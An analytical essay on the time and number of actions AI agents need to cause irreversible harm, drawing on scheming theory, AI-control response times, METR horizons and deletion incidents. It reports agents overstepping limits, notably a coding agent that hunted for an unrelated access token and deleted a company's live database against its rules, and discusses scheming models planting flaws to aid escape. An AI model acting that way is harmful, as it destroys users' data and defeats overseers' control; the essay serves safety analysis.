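# How much time and how many actions irreversible AI harms need

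## What counts as an action, an episode and an irreversible harm

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a command line, a browser, an email account or a payment system. An agent could do some kinds of harm in seconds. With the right password, for example, it can delete a company's records with one command. Other kinds of harm, such as taking control of an institution, seem to need months of steady work. The difference matters in AI safety because two common protections, limiting how long an agent runs and monitoring it while it runs, work much better against slow harm than fast harm.

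The central question is what damage an AI can complete before a run ends if it pursues a harmful aim only within that run and cares about nothing that happens afterwards.

The question comes partly from the theory of AI training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It considers one kind of model whose only goal is a high reward for its current task. If no AI takeover will be feasible for at least six months, Carlsmith writes, a model of this kind whose task ends sooner has no incentive to work towards one. It would even have an incentive to report other AIs that were plotting, if reporting earned it more reward.

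That is reassuring, but only about harms that take longer than the task. If a model can do the damage in an afternoon, it matters little that the model doesn't care about next year. Carlsmith adds that this reassurance weakens as tasks lengthen, and that developers who want AIs for long projects may well train them on very long tasks.

### Actions, episodes and harm that nobody can undo

An *action* is one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as running a command, making a payment or sending a message. Thinking through a plan is not an action. An agent that deletes a thousand files with one command takes one action, which gives an overseer one chance to step in. If it deletes the files one by one, it takes a thousand actions, and an overseer who stops it early could save most of the files. Minutes alone are therefore a poor measure, because a minute of an agent's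 work may include one action or hundreds.

An *episode* is one continuous run of an agent, from receiving a task to stopping. It may last seconds or many hours. *Access* means the permissions, passwords or authority the agent holds when the episode starts.

An *irreversible harm* is damage that nobody can undo, or that would cost more to undo than anyone could or would pay. Death is always irreversible. For most other harms, reversibility depends as much on the circumstances as on the act. A firm whose database is deleted loses an hour if it keeps a recent copy in another building, but it may go out of business if the only copy was on the same disk. A bank can sometimes recall a mistaken payment, or a court can order its return where the law allows, but after a cryptocurrency transfer to a stranger there is usually nobody to ask for the money back. A specialist might be able to recover lost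 data, but for more money than the owner has. The same command can therefore be a nuisance at one company and do irreversible harm at another, and quite possibly nobody will know which until someone tries to restore the backup.

### Preparation, execution, response and recovery

Four lengths of time decide how such an event turns out.

- *Preparation time* is the time an agent spends gaining the access, resources or position that the harmful act requires.
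- *Execution time* runs from the first harmful act to the last one needed.
- *Response time* runs from the first harmful act until someone notices the harm and can stop it.
- The *recovery window* is the period after the act in which people can still undo the damage.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital laboratory asks an agent to tidy its inventory system. The agent spends twenty minutes finding the password to the freezer controls, which is the preparation, then sends one command that switches a freezer off. Execution takes about a second. The samples inside thaw over eight hours, which is the recovery window. A technician who hears the alarm after three hours is too late to stop the command but can still save the samples. If the building is empty for the weekend, the same command destroys them because nobody responds within the eight hours.

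A harm fits in an episode if its preparation time plus its execution time is no longer than the episode, even if the effects appear later. The freezer harm fits in a half-hour episode, even though every sample is still sound when the agent stops. People can interrupt a harm only if their response time is shorter than its execution time. Otherwise, they have to rely on the recovery window.

Access affects the result more than anything else here. If the hospital had given the agent the freezer password at the start, the agent would have needed no preparation time, and the harm would have fitted in an episode of a few seconds. Work that other people did beforehand does not count toward the agent's time. A human plotter may need years to gain a position of trust that an administrator can give an agent in a minute.

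A harm that takes too long for one episode can also be spread over several, provided something carries over between them. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model planting a security flaw in an AI company's code to make a later escape easier. Planting the flaw may take minutes, even if the escape is months away.

Response time includes the time someone needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then described its new monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI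 expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the system surfaces the activity.

OpenAI can halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nearly all of the hour is therefore spent noticing and judging. These are targets for one of the richest AI developers, with staff on call; a small firm that leaves an agent running overnight would presumably do worse. A process like this can help with recovery from a harm with an execution time of one minute, but it can't interrupt the harm unless software blocks the action before it takes effect.

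### Two senses of "episode"

In the theory of AI training, *episode* has a narrower meaning, and confusing the two meanings leads to false comfort. Carlsmith distinguishes the "incentivized episode" from the "intuitive episode".

The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, this span cannot exceed six months, because no update to the model could have responded to anything later. It may be much shorter. A model can still end up caring about what happens after the span, even though training doesn't directly push it to. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes, and the model learns to want gold coins over all time. That goal can earn just as much reward within the ten minutes, so training doesn't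 push against it.

The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit developers pick, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user, with reward given at the end. Developers often assume that it matches the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimize, but it need not. In a toy problem from Carlsmith, an agent can, each day, either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. The question is whether training will teach the agent to give up its own point for the next day's agent.

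Whether the agent keeps the point or gives it away depends on the training method. Simple policy-gradient training, which strengthens behaviour that led to reward, teaches the agent to keep it. Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each option, sometimes teaches the agent to give it away, even when the method is set to ignore rewards from future episodes. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, two gave the point away almost 90% of the time.

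Here, *episode* means one run, from when the agent receives a task to when it stops. This is the everyday sense, extended from training to ordinary use. The main reason for this choice is that anyone with a log can measure a run, whereas Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is a theoretical object that is hard to measure or even define exactly. The drawback is that the fit test shows which harms an agent *could* complete in a run, but not which ones it would want to complete. If training in fact pressured a model to care about several runs together, the model could have reason to use one run to prepare for harm in the next.

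### Counting decisions: the low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, approached the same problem in 2021 by counting decisions instead of minutes. He called a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a situation, outcomes depend only on the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if, for example, the AI can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Low stakes is an assumption about the world in which the AI acts, so it may hold for a model at one company but not for the same model at another company that has given it more access.

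Formally, the AI makes *T* decisions in a row. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected value of how things turn out if the AI chooses y at step t and behaves well at every later step. Three quantities then matter:

- ρ is the largest possible gap in value between two choices at a single step, or the most that one decision can cost.
- k is the delay before correction: developers can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.
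- ρk is therefore the total damage that the AI can do before correction reaches it.

Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, within O(ρk√T). The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

The argument for this target has two steps. First, the single-step losses add up to the whole gap between the well-behaved AI and the real one, because the value of making the actual choice at step t and behaving well from then on is the same as the value of making the good choice at step t + 1, so the middle terms of the sum cancel. It is therefore enough to keep the sum small. Second, keeping it small is a standard problem in online learning, the mathematics of learning from a stream of decisions. For well-shaped (convex) problems, the usual training method has a total loss that grows only with √T. Neural networks are not convex, and Christiano's case for expecting a similar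 result for them is informal.

This invented example applies the formula to a shop that lets an agent approve refunds. A wrong refund costs at most $20, and staff correct the agent after every 100 decisions, so ρ is $20, k is 100 and ρk is $2,000. The figures below assume the fixed multiple is 1.

| Decisions (T) | Target loss (ρk√T) | Loss if every decision is wrong (ρT) | Target loss per decision |
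|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 million | $20 million | $2.00 |
| 100,000,000 | $20 million | $2 billion | $0.20 |

At 10,000 decisions, even an agent that got everything wrong would meet the target. The target becomes informative only once T is larger than k², and after that the loss per decision keeps falling. The shop can tolerate its agent's mistakes because it survives long enough to correct them.

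Now suppose the shop also lets the agent send money from its account, which holds $5 million. ρ jumps from $20 to $5 million. Reviewing more often no longer helps, because k cannot fall below 1, and ρk is then already everything the shop owns. An agent can also leave the low-stakes setting through k, with a modest loss on each of a great many quick decisions, as a trading program did at the firm Knight Capital in 2012. Here the count of decisions meets the clock. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 720 in an hour, so an hour's response time means that k is at least 720. (Strictly, Christiano's k lasts until retraining. Pausing the agent caps the damage sooner, but leaves its faults in place.)

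Christiano warned that an AI could do enormous harm even in a world where all big changes are slow. He imagined a society with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there couldn't understand what the AI was doing, things could get worse in a thousand small steps that nobody recognised as harmful. The formula offers no protection in that case, because it assumes a training signal that distinguishes good decisions from bad ones, and Christiano regarded finding one as the main remaining difficulty. In terms of the four times, a harm may take years to execute and still go uninterrupted because response time is even longer.

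### Speed and repair in company and EU rules

AI developers use similar distinctions to decide which dangers deserve most attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities and guards against them, sets five criteria for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The fifth criterion is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", which means that people feel it immediately or that it is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Whether a measure is feasible depends on cost and circumstances, so this criterion depends on them too, much like the definition of irreversible harm above.

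The "or" makes this criterion broad. A blackout could qualify on speed even if engineers restored power the next day, and a slow harm could qualify if no one could repair it. "Instantaneous" refers to when people feel the harm, not to execution time. Someone could release a pathogen in a minute, but weeks might pass before anyone fell ill. The criterion leaves out preparation time.

In the same document, OpenAI placed "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, on a secondary list for further research. OpenAI also listed possible safeguards against a model with bad aims, including designing the system so that the model lacks either the permissions or the means to persist long enough to do the harm.

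In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest danger levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

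OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and also covers a Californian law. It sets a much lower bar for harm. Systemic risk includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". Harm that builds up through many small incidents doesn't fit that wording well, but the document's danger levels do cover slow harm. The middle level for cyberattacks includes both "long-running stealthy" and "short-running aggressive" campaigns. The top level for loss of control describes a model that works alone for extended periods and can acquire resources while people are trying to stop it.

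## How long AI agents run and how often they act irreversibly

An agent can cause a harm within an episode only if the episode lasts long enough. People often confuse two kinds of evidence about episode length. Logs of real use record how many minutes agents work before they stop. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measure how difficult a task an agent can finish, with difficulty expressed as the hours a human would need. A model with a "five-hour time horizon" may therefore need only one hour to finish a task that takes a person five.

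### How long agents work before they stop

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, gives some of the most detailed public figures on running time. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the study measured the length of each turn. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. A turn is close to an episode, though a user who answers a question starts a new turn on the same task.

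The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes by February. Anthropic suggests that it may have fallen because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

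The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models could already work alone for longer than people let them, and that part of the increase came from users trusting the tool more and giving it harder work. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had largely switched from checking actions in advance to stopping the agent when something looked wrong, which works for slow mistakes but not for a harm that takes one action.

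Even a 45-minute turn is shorter than the hour that OpenAI's process for pausing suspicious activity can take. But these figures are ten months old and cover interactive sessions, so they probably understate the length of runs that people start and leave alone. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, the average user spent 20 hours a week with Claude Code. That figure measures total use, which may include hundreds of short turns a week.

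Some AI projects in 2026 lasted far longer. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In 11 days, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language with one engineer supervising, according to Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also in 11 days.

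These are the lengths of projects, and a project may consist of thousands of runs, each starting from files that earlier runs left. A project's length is therefore only an upper limit on the length of a single run. No agent on the Navier–Stokes project, for example, can have worked on it without a break for more than 88 hours. An 11-day project allows 11 days for a harm that can be spread over several runs, but it allows that long for a harm that must fit in a single run only if one agent worked the whole time without a break.

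### What a time horizon measures

METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how it calculates a horizon. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

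p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where p(t) is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 80%, which works out at h × 4<sup>−1/β</sup>. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%.

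People who want to delegate work care about the 80% horizon, or a stricter one. For irreversible harm, lower success rates matter too, because a one-in-ten chance of completing the harm is already alarming. On the same curve, the 10% horizon is nine times the 50% horizon, or 72 hours in this example. This extrapolation is rough. In a METR note on the method's limits, one of its main authors warns that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the range separately.

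METR states that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, although METR publishes no exact running times because these vary so much with the computing provider and the setup. Agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions, since they can often write in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error. An overseer therefore has less time and fewer occasions to step in.

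By spring 2026, METR's tests were almost too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with a new task suite. The suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives a doubling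 time of roughly 3.6 months for task length, which would mean about a tenfold increase in a year.

Models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. On the design tasks, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it.

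If an agent worked five times as fast as a person, which is one reading of "several times", it would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. That gives a rough scale for timing harms: 45 seconds for a typical interactive turn, 45 minutes for a very long one, about eight hours for a run that does a week of human work, and 11 days for a whole project.

### How far the horizons hold outside the tests

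OpenAI and Google have published horizons for work inside their own companies, with central estimates of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the best model of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam argues that the companies' figures undermine forecasts that rely on METR's chart.

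Part of that gap comes from the choice of comparison. When Naam compares each company's internal figure with a benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. Naam acknowledges the objections that this index may not be the ideal measure and that some real tasks may be impossible.

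Still, a factor of 33 is hard to dismiss, and other evidence supports it. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks were easier to do and to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

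This is a good reason to doubt that AI can handle a week of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to expect AI to do little harm. Many destructive acts resemble benchmark tasks, because the agent can check immediately whether the command worked and it doesn't matter whether a manager likes the result. Twelve minutes of skilled human work is also more than enough for a deletion or a payment. Harms that depend on winning allies or running a business for months are much more like the office work that models do badly.

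An agent's time horizon also depends on its tools. According to the METR note, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models have improved since, but agents are probably still more capable using a command line than a mouse.

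Even within software, any single time horizon is approximate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of this relationship, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the tasks lacked valid human timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

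*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings more closely. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 40-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate is reliable enough for planning, but a horizon shouldn't be used to decide whether a harm fits in an episode if the harm would take about as long as the horizon.

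Horizons also don't show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work, and concluded in 2026 that it falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that it falls. If every task carries a constant risk per minute but some tasks are riskier than others, nearly all the successes among the longest tasks come from the less risky kind, so the success rate falls more and more slowly with length. The risk then appears to decline during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

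Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding at a one-hour task twice should be as likely as succeeding at a two-hour task once. For five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao found that pairs of runs succeeded more often than this rule predicts. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, this suggests that the risk rises during a task, but it could also mean that the time humans take is a loose measure of difficulty. In the larger second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. At the least, an hour of good work by an agent is poor evidence that the next hour will be safer.

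### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's February study is also the main source on how often agents act irreversibly. Anthropic used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software. A tool call is a model's request to use a tool, for example to run a command or send a message. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds.

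The 0.8% is not a rate of irreversible harm, because it includes actions that are usually harmless, such as Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer. It may also miss some irreversible actions, because Claude could judge each call only from what it saw around it and may not have known whether a deleted file had a backup. The figure probably also understates the share of actions that are irreversible, because many tool calls only read a file or look something up and so affect nothing outside the agent.

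The sample has other limits. It covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Deployments that make more calls have more weight in the sample. Anthropic also couldn't tell real use from tests. The riskiest group of calls involved hidden code for stealing passwords to other services, and Anthropic believes that many such cases were security evaluations.

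Given those limits, the per-call rate gives only a rough estimate of how often a whole run includes something irreversible. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one irreversible call in 100 would be 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%. At one call every five seconds, 100 calls take a little over eight minutes.

Independence between calls is a poor assumption, though, and the probability depends heavily on it. Only the average number of irreversible calls does not require this assumption. The table shows how much the probability could change if calls were not independent, assuming for simplicity that all runs are equally long.

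| Calls in a run | Average number irreversible | Chance of at least one if calls are independent | Possible range without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.8% to 8% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.8% to 80% |
| 500 | 4 | 98% | 0.8% to 100% |

The share of runs that include an irreversible call is at the low end of the range if all such calls fall in a few runs that consist of nothing else, and at the high end if they are spread as evenly as possible across runs. The true share is very likely below the figure that assumes calls are independent, because an agent's task and access largely determine which calls it makes. An agent that edits code on a test machine may make thousands of calls without doing anything permanent, while one that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it replies. If 4% of 100-call runs made 20 irreversible calls each and the rest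 made none, the overall rate would still be 0.8%, but only one run in 25 would include an irreversible call.

Anthropic drew the calls in its sample one at a time and couldn't put them back into sequences, so the sample can't show how strongly such calls cluster. Nguyen and Fithian observed that when METR ran the same model on the same task several times, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent. These data measure task success rather than irreversible actions, but they show how much results can depend on the particular pairing of model and task.

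Clustering makes oversight easier in one way, since a company can concentrate on the few agents with permission to send, pay or delete. But those agents may take irreversible actions within seconds of each other. Missing access sometimes makes an agent pause, though an agent that already has the password doesn't need to stop and ask for it. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped of its own accord, 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or other access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

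## A company database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent there lacked a password it needed and searched for one instead of stopping to ask. It found an access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

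Unlike most incidents of this kind, this one has accounts from both sides. Crane put much of the blame on Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They disagree about who was at fault but agree on how the agent got the token and what request it sent.

### Three steps, then one request

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes this sequence:

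1. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the company's system, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login details.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

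Three steps came before the deletion, but none of them needed to change anything outside the agent, so the harm took only one action. An overseer who watched only for changes would have had no warning. Also watching what the agent read might have given some warning, because it is odd for a coding agent to search unrelated files for a token.

The nine seconds cover only the deletion itself. Crane doesn't say how long the search for the token took, and it may well have taken longer. The figure comes from Crane. Abdelwahab reproduces the request but gives no timing, and news reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) took the number from Crane's post. The exact time matters little, since nobody at a small company would have noticed the problem and stepped in within even a minute.

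Crane had already done the most important preparation by creating the token. It was meant for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not realise that it could also delete databases. According to Crane, Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited by workspace or project, though not by operation, and concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. Crane's token had the widest access available, which covered everything in the account.

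The agent also had written rules, including one against running destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat such details with caution because some came from the chatbot itself. That seems right, since a model's later explanation is not a log of what led to the decision. Whatever the reason for the deletion, the written rules did not limit what the agent could do with the token.

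### What PocketOS lost

Crane noticed quickly, and had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was fast, but the deletion had finished long before.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept charging them.

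More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but by then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, with large gaps. Crane's post therefore doesn't support the 30-hour outage mentioned in some reports, such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI incident database entry whose text the OECD labels as AI-generated.

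On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reported that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in. If so, the technical repair took up very little of the two or three days PocketOS waited.

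The permanent loss was therefore a Saturday of disrupted business and many hours of work at PocketOS and its customers, but probably not data.

The data survived because Railway kept copies that the agent couldn't reach. It stores these "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. Customers can also schedule their own backups, but the agent's request removed these along with the volume, or at least made them look unavailable to the customer.

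At the time, Railway gave people who deleted a volume by hand on its website 48 hours to undo it, but carried out a program's deletion request at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for requests from programs. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. Under the new rule, Crane, who noticed the deletion within minutes, could have undone it that afternoon.

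### Three later reports

Three incidents in autumn 2026 drew comparisons with PocketOS, but the evidence for them is weaker.

In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the only source is the developer's Reddit post, which the developer has since removed. The fullest retelling is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), whose title means "I broke something" and quotes the agent's message to the developer afterwards.

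The developer had asked the agent to make repairs on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing out the environment, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

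The agent did this with a cleanup script it had written itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. It may therefore have needed only two actions, writing the script and running it, to delete more than 50,000 files. If the pace was steady, the script deleted about 540 files a second. Unlike the request to Railway, the script could in principle have been interrupted. Stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of the files, but someone would have had to be watching already.

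The project's Git history didn't help, because the developer kept it on the same computer and the script damaged it too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. The developer had no copy elsewhere, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software and Windows snapshots, so some files may have been recoverable.

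The October case probably shouldn't count as an AI incident. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026), the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but it is the only party that has explained the cause under its own name.

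Whoever deleted the edit, it disappeared five weeks before the premiere, and TV4 moved the series to 2027, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the series again. This is slow and expensive, but TV4 was willing to pay for it.

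In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described asking Claude to renumber the pages of some lecture notes. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the whole current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. This too is one person's account, but Baude is named and has no obvious reason to invent it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he found the loss after returning from lunch, so we know only that the deletion took no longer than his lunch break.

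Baude recovered the files through the version history in Dropbox, a file-storage service. Dropbox kept earlier versions on its own servers, where Claude couldn't touch them. A synchronised folder without version history is poor protection against deletion, because synchronising repeats the deletion everywhere else.

### How copies and delays set the minimum time

One command could destroy years of work at PocketOS because the agent could reach a token that allowed it, and because the database and the customer's backups depended on the same volume. In the September incident, the live files and their history were on the same computer. The agents made the bad decisions and, at PocketOS, searched for the token, but the speed didn't depend on AI in either case. Any program with the same token could have deleted the PocketOS volume just as fast.

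Adding copies of the data helps only if the copies are independent. The table compares four ways of storing the data, assuming that each deletion takes nine seconds, as Crane reported, and that the data is gone for good once every copy is deleted.

| Arrangement | Deletions needed | Agent's working time | Time until the data is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy in one volume | 1 | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
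| Three volumes, all open to one token | 3 | 27 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Three volumes, one token, 48-hour delay | 3 | 27 seconds | 48 hours |
| Three volumes, one behind a login the agent lacks | 3 | 27 seconds plus the time to get the login | The same, or never if it can't get the login |

If the same token gave access to two more volumes, deleting all three would triple the number of actions but add only 18 seconds. A separate login would delay the agent far more, because it would have to obtain the password first. That could take days or prove impossible, unless the password was stored in a file with the token.

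A compulsory delay lengthens the recovery window, but the agent still finishes its part in 27 seconds, so the harm still fits in a very short episode. The delay protects the data only if somebody notices in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most offices open. PocketOS would have noticed in time, because a booking system that stops working attracts attention at once, but the loss of an archive that people open twice a year might go unnoticed until the delay had ended. The delay also gives no protection if the agent's token can cancel it.

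Encryption keys need a longer delay before deletion than databases do. Deleting a database removes one copy of it, but deleting the only key to an encrypted database makes every copy unreadable, including backups in other buildings. For this reason, some cloud providers wait days or weeks before deleting a key.

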